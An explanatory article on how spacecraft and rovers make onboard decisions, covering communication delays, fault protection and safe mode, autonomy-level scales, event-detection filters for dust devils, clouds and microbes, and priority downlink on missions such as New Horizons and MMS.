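# Graded autonomy in spacecraft and rovers: data filtering, priority downlink, waypoint driving and goal-level commands

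## Why spacecraft make some decisions alone, and how the degrees are described

Spacecraft autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to keep working, and to make some decisions about that work, without waiting for instructions from Earth. People on the ground set a mission's aims and plan most of its activities. They also set the limits within which onboard software can decide which images to keep, what to transmit first, which rock to measure, how to get around a boulder, or when to begin an activity. Space agencies have flown software that makes each of these decisions. The degree of autonomy can vary by task, so a single spacecraft may have wide freedom in one and none in another.

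### The command cycle and what slows it

A spacecraft mostly follows instructions written in advance. A team on Earth studies the latest data, agrees on what to do next and writes a command sequence, a list of instructions that the onboard computer executes in a fixed order or at fixed times. Engineers check the sequence against the available power, the state of the hardware and the mission's safety rules, then transmit it to the spacecraft over the uplink. The spacecraft carries out the sequence without live supervision, and the team learns whether the picture is sharp or a wheel slipped in sand only when the results arrive later on the downlink. For a Mars rover, this cycle commonly takes a sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

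Part of the wait comes from distance, because radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Mars is between roughly 55 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there, and the reply takes as long again. The one-way trip takes between half an hour and an hour to Jupiter, and about four hours to Neptune. The delay is longest for Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977. It reached a distance of one light-day, about 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. In Strickland (2025), *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*, project manager Suzanne Dodd explains that if she sends a greeting at 8 a.m. on Monday, she gets the reply at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday.

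The delay causes the most trouble when something breaks. Four days before Voyager 1 passed the one-light-day mark, NASA's team learned that an antenna in Australia was still receiving the spacecraft's carrier signal, the bare radio tone, but no science or engineering data. NASA suspected the onboard computer that collects and formats the readings, and IBTimes UK reported that finding the cause could take weeks or longer. Engineers must wait two days to see the effect of each diagnostic command.

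Contact is also intermittent. NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large dish antennas in California, Spain and Australia, divides its time among many missions, and planets turn their landers away from Earth as they rotate. The Sun sometimes comes between Earth and a spacecraft and disrupts the radio link, an event called solar conjunction. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) mentions a proposed Mercury lander that would have to work through a night with no ground contact for six weeks. Even the Moon, little more than a light-second away, has a hemisphere that never faces Earth. A rover on that side needs a relay satellite. *Final Report of the Endurance Science Workshop 2023* (Keane, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) records that the planners of one such rover concept, Endurance, assumed relay passes of 3 to 8 hours a day.

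During a pass, the data rate limits how much data gets through. Endurance's relay would carry 8 megabits per second. Voyager 1's data arrive at about 160 bits per second (The Watchers, *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line*, 2026), 50,000 times slower. At that rate, a one-megabyte image would take about 14 hours to arrive.

Onboard decisions ease the shortage of communication, but they use energy and computing capacity, which are also scarce. One power source has to supply the radio, instruments, heaters, motors and computer, and the heaters are needed even while the machine waits for instructions. Voyager 1 runs on heat from decaying plutonium and loses about 4 watts of power every year. According to The Watchers, its radio transmitter alone uses about 23 watts. Engineers have switched off its instruments one after another, and two have remained in use since April 2026. Onboard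 computers also have to stay within limits on power and weight and survive radiation, so their processors are far slower than those in desktop computers. Participants in a 2018 NASA-sponsored workshop on autonomy concluded that the RAD750, a processor NASA has long used, cannot handle the autonomy that future missions need.

### When waiting fails

Amini and colleagues treat the command cycle as a control loop with a characteristic time. Written out, that time is a sum:

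T(loop) = 2d/c + t(contact) + t(data) + t(people)

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light, t(contact) is the wait for an antenna or relay, t(data) is the transmission time, and t(people) is the time people need to analyse the data and plan and check the next commands. The light delay dominates for Voyager 1, but for a Mars rover it takes up only 40 minutes of a day-long cycle. A faster radio or a quicker planning team would help the rover, but neither would let anyone steer it by hand.

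A spacecraft must decide for itself when it has to respond in less time than T(loop), because a decision from Earth would arrive too late. Amini and colleagues give the example of Deep Impact, a NASA mission in which one spacecraft had to strike Comet Tempel 1 while another watched. The comet was about 7 kilometres across and the closing speed was 10 kilometres per second, so in one minute the impactor covered more than eighty times the width of its target. Navigators on Earth could not determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit in advance, so the impactor had to do the final steering on board. Engineers accepted this because they could model and supervise the navigation software well enough to trust it.

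A spacecraft has to make decisions on board when events are both fast and unpredictable. This is why guidance and fault protection were the first functions to become autonomous, and why flying, landing and driving on unfamiliar ground also require autonomy. A helicopter in the thin air of Mars, for example, has to correct its balance many times a second in gusts that nobody can forecast from Earth. By contrast, a camera that must photograph a moon during a flyby of a few minutes needs no autonomy if navigators know months ahead where the moon will be, because a timed command is enough.

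Many proposals call for autonomy where it would be useful but isn't strictly necessary, which is a weaker argument. The spacecraft could wait for instructions, but waiting would use up its limited working life. A rover that stops to ask for advice at every uncertainty is safe but gets very little done. Intrepid, another lunar rover concept, would have to cover 1,800 kilometres in four years, and at that pace people could step in no more than once every 6 to 16 kilometres. Amini and colleagues also argue that autonomy would save money. NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on mission operations over ten years, so a saving of 20 percent would have freed $480 million. The 20 percent is an assumption, and Amini and colleagues, mostly engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), are making a case for investment. Still, they point out that missions do not regularly adopt autonomous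 functions that have already worked in flight, which they attribute to institutional culture. Project managers have reason to be cautious, because extra science is welcome but a software fault that loses the spacecraft ends the mission.

### Fault protection and safe mode

Fault protection is the oldest and most widespread case of a decision that engineers leave to a spacecraft. Onboard rules stop an activity or put the spacecraft in a safe state when some quantity exceeds a limit. The spacecraft has to act alone because a short circuit or tumbling can drain its batteries long before anyone on Earth knows of the problem. Amini and colleagues trace onboard decision-making back to Mariner 6 and 7 and Viking, missions to Mars in the 1960s and 1970s that could retry a critical sequence after a failure.

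*Space segment operability* (2025), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), sets common requirements for such functions on European missions. The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write ECSS engineering standards together, and each mission tailors the requirements to its own needs. This standard divides fault management into three steps. Onboard software detects a failure by comparing readings such as temperatures, voltages and pointing angles with preset limits. It isolates the failure, for instance by switching off the faulty unit to keep the damage from spreading. In some cases it also recovers the lost function, typically by switching to a spare.

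Much of the engineering goes into keeping these rules from overreacting. A single odd reading must not trigger a response, so the software requires consecutive odd readings or confirmation from a second sensor. Each failure should be handled at the lowest level that can deal with it. For example, a data link first repeats a garbled message, and the problem passes upward only if the repeats fail, with the ground team as the last resort. Each response must also be deterministic, leaving the spacecraft in a configuration that engineers know beforehand.

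If a failure affects a function that the whole spacecraft depends on, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its planned work, keeps itself stable and maintains a permanent radio link with Earth so that operators can begin repairs. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that a spacecraft be able to last in safe mode without contact for the longest solar conjunction plus ten days. If the spacecraft cannot reach safe mode, it falls back to survival mode, in which the link to Earth may be intermittent.

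Safe mode protects the hardware but disrupts the mission, sometimes severely. Jupiter's radiation pushed NASA's Galileo orbiter into safe mode several times. While operators had no control, its safing software held the spacecraft at an angle to the Sun that kept its instruments from overheating. For Dawn, which flew to the dwarf planet Ceres, the damage was to the schedule, because its electric engine pushed very gently and had to run almost without pause. Four days of missed thrust delayed its first planned orbit of Ceres by 26 days, and Amini and colleagues cite a projection that seven missed days could have delayed it by about fifty.

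The two sources disagree about whether a spacecraft should recover from safe mode by itself. Amini and colleagues want spacecraft that can restore themselves to working order after a fault, because a safe mode during a flyby of Jupiter's moon Europa could lose the measurements the mission was built to make. The ECSS standard leaves recovery from safe mode under ground control. The previous edition, ECSS (2008), had a table with two levels of fault management: at F1 the spacecraft makes itself safe and reports, and at F2 it also resumes normal operations by itself. The 2025 edition omits this table but still calls for onboard recovery from lesser failures. Both positions are reasonable, but for different missions. During a quiet cruise, an extra week of diagnosis does little harm, and a spacecraft that restarts its work without understanding the fault may repeat it. During a flyby, missed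 measurements cannot be made up later.

### Two ways of grading autonomy

The ECSS standard (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, in force since 15 October 2025) has four levels of execution for ordinary, non-emergency operations, the same four as in the 2008 edition. The right-hand column below follows one request, for a photograph of a crater, through all four levels. This example is an illustration and is not part of the standard.

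| Level | How operations run | A photograph of a crater |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls operations in real time; the spacecraft stores commands only for safety | An operator sends the shutter command and waits for the picture |
| E2 | The spacecraft executes operations that the ground planned in advance, from an onboard schedule | The camera fires at 14:05, whether the air is clear or full of dust |
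| E3 | Operations adapt: events on board start stored procedures | A reading of clear air starts the camera procedure, and dust holds it back |
| E4 | Operations follow goals, and onboard software re-plans the mission to meet them | The team asks for a clear picture this week; software finds a time for it, and another if that one fails |

E1 is hardly available in deep space, where delays of minutes or hours rule out real-time control, so E2 is the practical starting point. E4 requires an onboard planner, which is flight software that turns requested activities into a schedule and revises it as conditions change. The standard does not rank the levels by merit. How much autonomy a mission needs depends on its constraints, including how long an outage it can accept and how often ground stations can reach it. At every level, ground controllers must be able to switch each autonomous function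 on and off individually. In normal operation, a function they have switched off stays off until they switch it on again.

The levels describe how a spacecraft carries out its operations but give little indication of how much it chooses. A rule that delays one photograph until the dust settles and a program that picks one rock out of a hundred could both count as E3, though the program has far more room for judgement and error. ECSS also has two separate levels for data storage. At D1 the spacecraft can store essential data through an outage, and at D2 it can store all data. Neither level covers deciding which data are worth keeping.

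*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out an older scale. Its ten levels of automation became a standard reference in research on people and machines, and later work usually gives them in shortened form. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts on its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It then always informs the human at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer acts without regard to the human.

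Unlike the European levels, this scale describes who has the final say and who is informed. But it assumes an operator who can respond with little delay. Level 6, which gives the operator time to object, makes poor sense for a distant spacecraft, since that time would have to exceed the whole command loop, and by then the team could have written the command itself. In practice, people on Earth authorise a kind of decision and its limits in advance, and the spacecraft makes individual decisions at something like level 7, where it acts and then reports to the ground. ECSS requires such a report for every operationally significant action that the spacecraft's autonomous functions take.

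### Automation, autonomy and the two jobs of a rover

People use "automatic" and "autonomous" loosely, and official definitions of autonomy differ slightly. NASA's 2015 technology roadmap, quoted by Amini and colleagues, defines autonomy as "the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control." The European standards body ECSS defines it as the capability to manage normal operations or contingencies for a given period without intervention from the ground. A spacecraft that works through ten days of timed commands is autonomous for ten days by the European definition. One could argue that it is not autonomous by NASA's, because the goals belong to the people who wrote the commands.

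Automation carries out steps that people have already fixed. Autonomy begins where software selects among several possible steps according to what it finds, without waiting for Earth. The difference does not depend on complexity. A sequence of thousands of commands that takes a spacecraft through a flyby is automation if every command has a set time, while software that uses a three-line rule to compare two readings and pick an instrument makes a small decision. Fault protection is close to the border between the two. Engineers wrote both the trigger and the response, but the spacecraft's readings determine whether and when the response runs.

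Keane and colleagues divide rover autonomy into two kinds. Driving autonomy is the ability to navigate, drive and operate on the surface with little or no human intervention. Science autonomy is the ability to analyse raw scientific data on board, make decisions from the analysis, and summarise or rank data for transmission. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has software for both. A rover could easily have the first without the second. It could then cross a boulder field unaided but have no way to distinguish an interesting rock from a dull one.

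The Endurance rover concept shows why planners treat driving autonomy and science autonomy separately. It calls for a drive of about 2,000 kilometres across the far side of the Moon in four years, with stops at 12 sites to collect up to 100 kilograms of samples for astronauts to bring home. The rover would have to travel at about 1 kilometre per hour by day and by night. Although the Moon is close, people on Earth could not steer the rover at that pace because the relay satellites are available for only part of the day. The mission therefore requires driving autonomy but not science autonomy. The workshop's participants thought that science autonomy could still add a good deal, for instance by letting the rover photograph its surroundings every few hundred metres instead of every few kilometres and stop when the software detects something unusual. But every such stop takes time from the drive,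 and Keane and colleagues leave it to a future science team to define which discoveries, if any, would justify leaving the planned route.

A bad driving decision can strand the rover permanently, whereas a bad scientific decision usually loses an observation, a few hours or some data, and the mission continues. But a bad scientific decision can go unnoticed, because scientists on Earth don't know about a rock that the software never reported.

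### Four questions about a delegated decision

Labels such as "E3" or "autonomous" leave out much of what matters about a particular piece of software. Four plain questions bring it out:

1. What does the software choose?
2. From which options?
3. By whose criterion?
4. What can stop the choice, or undo it?

Onboard software may choose a time, a place, a target, a path or what happens to a file. It helps to describe each choice narrowly, because software that can choose the minute of a measurement may not be allowed to decide whether the measurement happens. The options may be three that engineers listed before launch, or every patch of ground a rover can reach. People can examine each outcome of a short list beforehand, but with an open range they can only examine the rules and test samples of the results.

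The criterion is the standard for choosing between options, such as the brightest rock, the shortest safe path or the least energy. It may be set by a scientist who changes it every week or by a programmer who fixed it years before. Software can apply a criterion correctly and still choose badly if the criterion doesn't reflect what the scientists wanted.

The ability to stop an action is separate from the ability to undo it. Operators can reverse a schedule change the next day, but they cannot recover an image that the software erased before transmitting it, or a rover that has slid into a crater. Distance makes it harder to stop an action before it causes permanent damage. If a signal takes 20 minutes to travel each way, the first sign of trouble reaches Earth 20 minutes late, and a stop command sent immediately arrives 40 minutes after the trouble began. Anything that must stop a rover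 at the edge of a slope therefore has to be on board before the drive starts.

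## Detecting events on board and discarding the rest

Data filtering is onboard analysis that determines which data a spacecraft keeps, reduces or discards. It is useful when an instrument can record far more than the downlink can carry and most of the recordings contain nothing of interest. For example, a rover could film the plain around it for an hour to catch one whirlwind, but sending the whole hour would leave no downlink capacity for other data.

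### The steps of a filter

Filtering begins when an instrument acquires data, usually images. Software then extracts features, measurable properties such as the brightness of a patch, its outline or its movement between frames. A classifier uses these features to judge whether the data contain the event. The classifier may be a single comparison with a fixed limit or a model trained on labelled examples. Depending on the result, the software keeps the whole image, crops it to the area around the event, replaces it with a summary, or deletes it. For example, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite could reduce a volcano image to a map of its hot pixels. If there were too many hot pixels for the data allowance, it sent only the first ones, up to a set number, according to *Onboard Science Product Generation on the Earth Observing One Mission and Beyond* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2009).

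Ordinary compression saves much less. Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures*, estimate that methods such as JPEG can shrink data by at most 10 to 50 times before the damage becomes apparent. A convincing search for microbes on an icy moon could require 10,000 times more raw data than a mission can send. A filter can come closer to that ratio because its designers program it to select what scientists want. This also limits filtering, because scientists can't specify what they don't yet know about.

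### Dust devils and clouds on Mars

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004, were the first to analyse science data on the planet's surface, looking for clouds and dust devils (whirlwinds that carry dust). Spirit's team at first relied on luck to photograph dust devils. The Planetary Society's *Gusev dust devil, sol 459* describes the team's next method. Spirit took 21 images in a row and sent thumbnails of all of them, along with a few full images. The team studied these and requested the other full images that seemed to show a dust devil. Because people did the filtering, each choice had to wait for a round of communication with Earth.

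Castano, Estlin and colleagues, in *OASIS*, describe the software that moved this choice onto the rovers. The dust-devil detector depends on motion. Over a few minutes almost nothing in a Martian landscape moves except dust, so a difference between two images of the same scene is probably a dust devil. But a dust devil is dust against a dusty background, and its trace can be fainter than the camera's noise. The software therefore smooths the images and averages several of them, which weakens the random noise. It then subtracts the average from the image under test:

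D(x, y) = I(x, y) − A(x, y)

Here, I is the brightness of a pixel in the test image, A is its brightness in the average, and D is the difference, in which rocks and hills cancel out. The software removes differences that could be noise, groups the remaining pixels into blobs, and draws a box around each one, with a margin so the box holds the whole dust devil.

The cloud detector needs only one image. It starts from smooth patches of sky and expands them until they meet the sharp change in texture at the skyline. It then classifies strong variations in brightness within the sky as cloud. If it misplaces the skyline, it can therefore mistake a hill for a cloud. The sky-finding step alone was correct in about 90 percent of 301 images from Opportunity.

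Castano and colleagues tested both detectors on images that the rovers had already sent to Earth. The dust-devil detector reached 85 percent accuracy on 385 Spirit images in 25 sequences, using averages of four consecutive images. The cloud detector was just over 93 percent accurate on 210 Opportunity images that a scientist had labelled. Its 14 errors were 11 false alarms and three missed clouds, all of which the scientist had marked as only possible clouds. The team then uploaded both detectors to the rovers, where early trials succeeded.

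When the software detected an event, it flagged the image or the whole sequence for transmission, and the rover didn't have to send the rest. According to the survey *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (Momennasab, 2021), the rovers could also send only the part of an image that contained the event. The rovers could watch for longer because empty images no longer used up the downlink. The software could also summarise a result. In an example from JPL's *Onboard Science* (2007), an image with an obvious cloud took up 2Mb of onboard memory, while a black-and-white thumbnail marking the cloud took up 512 bytes.

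The amount of data a filter can discard depends on how often the event occurs and what the software sends when it finds one. Guzewich and co-workers examined 1,260 image sequences from NASA's Curiosity rover and found wind lifting dust in 42.7 percent of the sequences but only 9.5 percent of the individual images. A perfect detector that sent every sequence containing an event would therefore discard 57 percent of the sequences, while one that sent only the images showing an event would discard about 90 percent of the images. But sending single images would lose the frames just before and after the event, which scientists may need to see how a dust devil forms and dissipates.

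### Cloudy images in Earth orbit

Clouds spoil many satellite images of land and sea. The European Space Agency's Phi-sat-1, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, launched in September 2020 with a neural network, a classifier that learns its numerical settings from examples. The network estimated how much of each image was cloud, so that images with more than 70 percent cloud could be discarded instead of sent to Earth. The satellite's successor, Phi-sat-2, launched in August 2024 with several onboard applications, including ones that detect clouds, find ships and turn images into street maps.

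A filter that rejects cloudy images carries different risks from one that searches for dust devils. The dust-devil detector keeps only what it was designed to find, so it discards anything its designers didn't anticipate, whereas a cloud filter still lets through an image of something unexpected under a clear sky. The effects of errors also differ. A false detection by the cloud filter loses a clear image, while a missed cloud only wastes some transmission time. With the dust-devil detector, a missed detection is the error that loses data. Even correctly classifying an image as cloudy can lose useful data, because an image that is three-quarters cloud may still have a useful clear quarter.

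### Swimming cells in microscope video

The Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor is a prototype suite of six instruments that JPL built to search for microbes in water from icy moons, such as Jupiter's Europa and Saturn's Enceladus. Two of its microscopes film the same sample of water. One records holograms, from which a computer can later reconstruct depth, and the other records particles that glow under a laser. A standard 20-second video is 1.26 gigabytes. Under one mission concept, a Europa lander would return roughly 190 megabytes over its 30-day life, less than a sixth of one video. Lossless compression shrinks a hologram video by only 13 percent.

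Wronkiewicz and colleagues wrote a detector called HELM for the holographic microscope. It searches for motility, or self-propelled movement, which is a sign of life that does not depend on an organism's chemistry. HELM processes a video in six steps:

1. It reduces each frame to a quarter of its pixels and checks the video for vibration, irregular timing and overcrowding.
2. It compares every frame with the median frame and groups the pixels that differ into particles.
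3. It links each particle to the nearest one in the next frame, then joins the fragments into tracks.
4. It computes 23 features for each track. They include speed, changes of direction and sinuosity, which is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends.
5. A random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, estimates the probability that the particle is swimming.
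6. The software saves the track coordinates, full-resolution crops of particles and a "motion history image", a single picture in which colour shows when each pixel changed most.

HELM's products for one video average 667 kilobytes, about 1,900 times less than the raw data. FAME, a similar detector for the glowing particles, reduces the data about 2,200 times. Sending five crops of each particle instead of one roughly halves both ratios. From Enceladus, at 34 kilobits per second, the compressed raw video would take three days to send, while HELM's products with five crops per particle would take less than six minutes. Processing a video took about two minutes on the team's field computer. The team estimates that an older flight processor would take ten times as long, still far less time than sending the raw video.

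To measure errors, the team had people mark 778 tracks in 41 laboratory videos, including 213 tracks of swimming organisms. The random forest scored 0.92 on a standard measure, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen swimmer as more likely to be swimming than a randomly chosen drifter 92 percent of the time. Tracking was weaker, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels. In simulated videos crowded with particles, tracking performance fell by more than half.

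Crowding was also the problem at Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California where the team tested the whole suite for a week. Only two clearly swimming organisms appeared, for 12 seconds in several hours of holographic video. HELM had trouble tracking particles whose paths kept crossing, but people who looked through the motion history images found both organisms in about ten minutes. One had left a zigzag among the straight streaks of drifting particles. Two organisms are too few to give an error rate, but the motion history images, the simplest summary, worked where the trained classifier had trouble. That is a good reason to send more than the classifier's output.

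### Where to set the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which it counts as a detection. Suppose a camera takes N images, of which E contain an event. The detector finds a share d of the events and raises a false alarm on a share f of the other images. On average:

images sent = dE + f(N − E)

events lost = (1 − d)E

Suppose a spacecraft takes 1,000 images, 10 of which show an event, and its detector has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On average, the detector flags 9 of the 10 events and 49.5 of the 990 empty images, so the spacecraft sends about 59 images instead of 1,000. If the software deletes the rest, the missed event can't be recovered.

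This detector labels 95 percent of the images correctly, but only 15 percent of the images it sends contain an event. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate but would miss every event. To interpret accuracy figures such as those for the Mars detectors, readers therefore also need the number of events in the test and the split between misses and false alarms.

The table shows the effect of moving the threshold. The rates are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes the link can carry only 50 of the flagged images, chosen at random.

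| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Images flagged | Events lost by the filter | Events received if only 50 images fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 17 | 3 | 7 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 59 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 208 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

Lowering the threshold saves more events only while the link has room for the extra images. With room for 50 images, the low threshold does worst, because empty images crowd out real events. Wronkiewicz and colleagues therefore set no penalty for false alarms in themselves, but an effectively infinite one if they push the real evidence out of a transmission. They also assume that a properly prepared sample with life in it contains more than one organism, so the detector can miss some and still find life. This assumption doesn't apply to an event that happens only once.

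In practice, catching most events may mean tolerating many false alarms. Tech Briefs' *Real-Time Detection of Dust Devils* describes a detector that searches air-pressure readings for the brief dip a passing dust devil causes. On old data from the Mars Pathfinder lander, it missed only 8 percent of dust devils, but its false-detection rate was 57 percent. That could be a good tradeoff for choosing which data to send, because dust devils are infrequent and most readings would still stay on board, but it would be a poor result for an alarm that stops a rover.

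### Discoveries that a filter can lose

A filter built for known phenomena can throw away unknown ones without anybody noticing. The dust-devil detector would respond to anything that moved but ignore a strange object that stood still. HELM's most influential features compare each particle with the others in the video, so Wronkiewicz and colleagues expect it to do worse with a lone particle or with cells that swim in unison. In one laboratory video it underrated organisms that swam in slow curves, partly because its training data held few such paths. Those organisms were from Earth, and life elsewhere could differ far more from the training data.

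Missions without a filter also miss discoveries, because engineers usually plan only as many observations as the link can carry, so the spacecraft never records most of what it could. HiRISE, a high-resolution camera in orbit around Mars, covered only 3 to 4 percent of the planet between 2006 and 2022. A filter that lets a camera watch ten times longer may bring back more surprises, even if it discards most of the images. This argument for filtering is strong when the filter adds observations, but not when it discards images that the spacecraft would otherwise have sent. A filter that cannot recognise a recurring phenomenon will also reject it every time, whereas a fixed schedule misses events by chance and will eventually capture it.

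Novelty detection is meant to solve this by flagging whatever is unusual. Castano and colleagues developed three versions for rocks. The first groups known rocks by similar features and measures how far a new rock is from the centre of the nearest group. The second estimates how probable the new rock is, given the earlier ones. The third draws a boundary around the features of all earlier rocks and flags new rocks that fall outside it. Each version can only use the features its designers chose to measure, such as brightness, texture, size and shape, so a rock with extraordinary chemistry and an ordinary appearance would not stand out. The software also has to find the rock first, and the team's rock finder missed many. In 65 Spirit images, 92 percent of the regions it identified were rocks, but its detection rate was among the lowest of the methods the team compared.

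Another safeguard is to send a random sample of the rejected images so that people can audit the filter. If an unknown phenomenon appears in a share p of the rejects, a sample of n images has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including it. For a phenomenon in 1 percent of the rejects, 20 images give an 18 percent chance and 300 images give 95 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch repeated mistakes, provided that someone studies the images with an open mind, but it is unlikely to catch a single event. If one of 941 rejected images shows something unique, a sample of 20 has about a 2 percent chance of including it.

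The most direct safeguard is to keep the rejected data until people on Earth approve their deletion, so that they can still find events the software missed. Wronkiewicz and colleagues want raw videos to stay on board so that scientists can request them or have the software process them again with new settings. To make such requests, scientists need some view of the stored data. A thumbnail that marks only detected clouds would not show anything else, but a small copy of the picture, like those Spirit sent before it had a detector, could reveal something unexpected.

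Retaining data until a decision is made requires enough memory for everything the instruments record in the meantime. A hundred raw microscope videos would fill 126 gigabytes. When the memory is full, the spacecraft must either stop observing or delete something without approval. On a lander designed to last 30 days, scientists also have to find any overlooked video before the lander stops working, because any data still on board will be lost.

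## Ranking data for transmission and sending full resolution selectively

Priority downlink sends data in order of estimated value, highest first. Scientists can request even the lowest-ranked image for as long as the spacecraft stores it, which they cannot do with an image that a filter has deleted.

How long that is depends on the memory. Let R(in) be the rate at which the instruments record data, R(out) the rate at which the radio sends them, and M the free memory. If R(in) is larger than R(out), the memory is full after

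t = M / (R(in) − R(out))

Once the memory is full, each new recording has to replace an old one, and in the long run a share 1 − R(out)/R(in) of the data never reaches Earth. The ranking then acts as a filter, because the spacecraft overwrites the lowest-ranked data. With 100 gigabits of free memory, 10 gigabits of new data a day and a link that carries 2 gigabits a day, the memory fills after 12.5 days, and the spacecraft then loses 80 percent of what it records.

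### Previews from Pluto

NASA's New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in July 2015, never reached that point. It recorded its Pluto data in one large batch and only had to store it until the radio had sent it. Spaceflight Now's *Final Pluto data transmission received from flyby probe* (2016) reports a volume of more than 50 gigabits and an average rate of about 2,000 bits per second. Sending 50 gigabits at that rate without a break would take 289 days. The transmission took 15 months, partly because the spacecraft had to manoeuvre and other missions needed the antennas. The last piece, part of an observation of Pluto and its moon Charon, arrived on 25 October 2016, according to Space Daily's *Last Bits of 2015 Pluto Flyby Data Received on Earth* (2016).

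With such a long wait, the order of transmission matters a good deal. In September 2015, 95 percent of the data, including the highest-resolution images, were still on board, as the mission's principal investigator, Alan Stern, explained in *Pluto Probe Starts Beaming Home 'Treasure Trove' of Flyby Data*. The spacecraft was originally going to spend two months sending a "browse" set of mostly compressed copies, then start again with the uncompressed data. But Lakdawalla (2015), in *Pretty Pictures*, reports that Stern dropped the browse stage and chose to send the full data set without loss straight away, because he had seen bad JPEG artefacts, false patterns left by compression, in the images that arrived in July.

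Previews save transmission time when they help people decide what not to request. New Horizons was going to send everything, so its previews would not have saved any time. They would have given scientists an early look at the whole encounter and some insurance if the spacecraft had failed halfway through the transmission, but they would have delayed the full-quality data by two months. The artefacts also made the early look less useful, because much of the interest was in fine detail. Because of these artefacts, Lakdawalla warned readers not to trust the finest details of one newly released picture.

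### Choosing seconds out of days

The Magnetospheric Multiscale mission (MMS) can't transmit all the data it collects. Before launch, planners expected its four spacecraft to collect about 100 gigabits a day and transmit about 4. The spacecraft fly in formation around Earth to study magnetic reconnection, in which magnetic field lines break, rejoin and release energy into the surrounding particles. Their main targets are electron diffusion regions, where the field lines break. These regions can be as little as 3 kilometres across and last only tenths of a second. MMS measured just over 50 in its first five years, according to NASA's *Finding Magnetic Eruptions in Space, With an AI Assistant*.

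The instruments record at two rates simultaneously. The spacecraft sends the low-rate data down after each orbit and keeps the high-rate "burst" data in memory. A scientist on duty, known as the Scientist in the Loop, studies the low-rate data and selects the intervals whose burst data the spacecraft should send. According to NASA, the scientist has 24 hours to search 84 hours of measurements. The spacecraft overwrites the rest of the burst data.

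The low-rate preview data are too coarse to show a diffusion region, so scientists use them to look for crossings of the magnetopause, the boundary between Earth's magnetic field and the Sun's, where reconnection often happens. A preview can therefore be useful without showing the event itself, if it shows something that tends to accompany the event. A single orbit can include from 2 to 100 crossings, mixed with similar-looking features.

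Each selected interval receives a score, called the figure of merit, and a priority category. According to the review *Advanced methods for analyzing in-situ observations of magnetic reconnection* (2023), category 0 is for calibration and critical data, category 1 for the primary science, and categories 2 to 4 for lesser goals. Once the stored burst data pass a threshold, the spacecraft overwrites category 4 first to make room for new measurements. The review's memory records from October and November 2022 show that MMS could store and send all of its highest-priority data.

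Onboard software also makes selections. It combines the measurements xᵢ into a single trigger number:

trigger number = Σ (Gᵢxᵢ + Oᵢ)

The gains Gᵢ set how strongly each measurement counts, and the offsets Oᵢ shift the result. Scientists can change both when their objectives change. Some other missions, including NASA's twin Sun-observing STEREO spacecraft, start high-rate recording only when a trigger fires, so they never record high-rate data for an event the trigger misses. MMS has enough memory to record at the high rate throughout its region of interest, which gives a person time to find what the trigger missed.

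Since October 2019, a neural network on the ground has suggested intervals too. Matthew Argall and his collaborators trained it on examples of magnetopause crossings, and it uses the measurements before and after each moment, much as a scientist would. Through March 2020, it selected 171 of the 219 crossings that the scientists on duty selected, or 78 percent. The scientists selected 71 percent of the network's suggestions and 64 percent of the onboard software's. The two automated systems had few selections in common, so scientists benefit from seeing both. But these percentages measure agreement with people, who don't always agree with each other, and don't show how many diffusion regions each method would have caught.

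Barbara Giles, the mission's senior project scientist, told NASA that such techniques would make the Scientist in the Loop redundant within a few years. The 2023 review still describes human selection as the primary method, although it calls the work tedious. At the time of NASA's account, 73 volunteers shared the job in week-long shifts, and fatigue was a constant concern.

### What a preview is worth

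A hypothetical example shows when previews are useful. A spacecraft has taken 20 images of 60 megabits (Mbit) each, 2 of them valuable, and can send 200 Mbit in total. If it sends full images without knowing which are valuable, it can send three. On average, these include 3 × 2/20 = 0.3 valuable images, with a 28 percent chance of including at least one.

Suppose the spacecraft first sends a 1 Mbit preview of every image. The previews use 20 Mbit and leave 180 Mbit, still enough for three full images. If people can recognise the valuable images in the previews, they can request both and still have room for one more. In general, with n images of size s, previews of size p and a budget B, the number of full images that fit is (B − np)/s, rounded down. Previews of 5 Mbit would use half the budget and leave room for only one full image.

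This approach requires another command cycle, during which all 20 images must stay in memory. An onboard ranker avoids the wait but makes mistakes. The table uses an assumed 70 percent chance that the ranker places each valuable image among its top three.

| Method | Full images sent | Valuable ones, on average | Extra command cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 3 | 0.3 | No |
| 1 Mbit previews, then requests | 3 | 2 | Yes |
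| 5 Mbit previews, then requests | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Onboard ranker | 3 | 1.4 | No |
| Onboard ranker and 1 Mbit previews together | 3 | 1.4 | Only to request a missed image |

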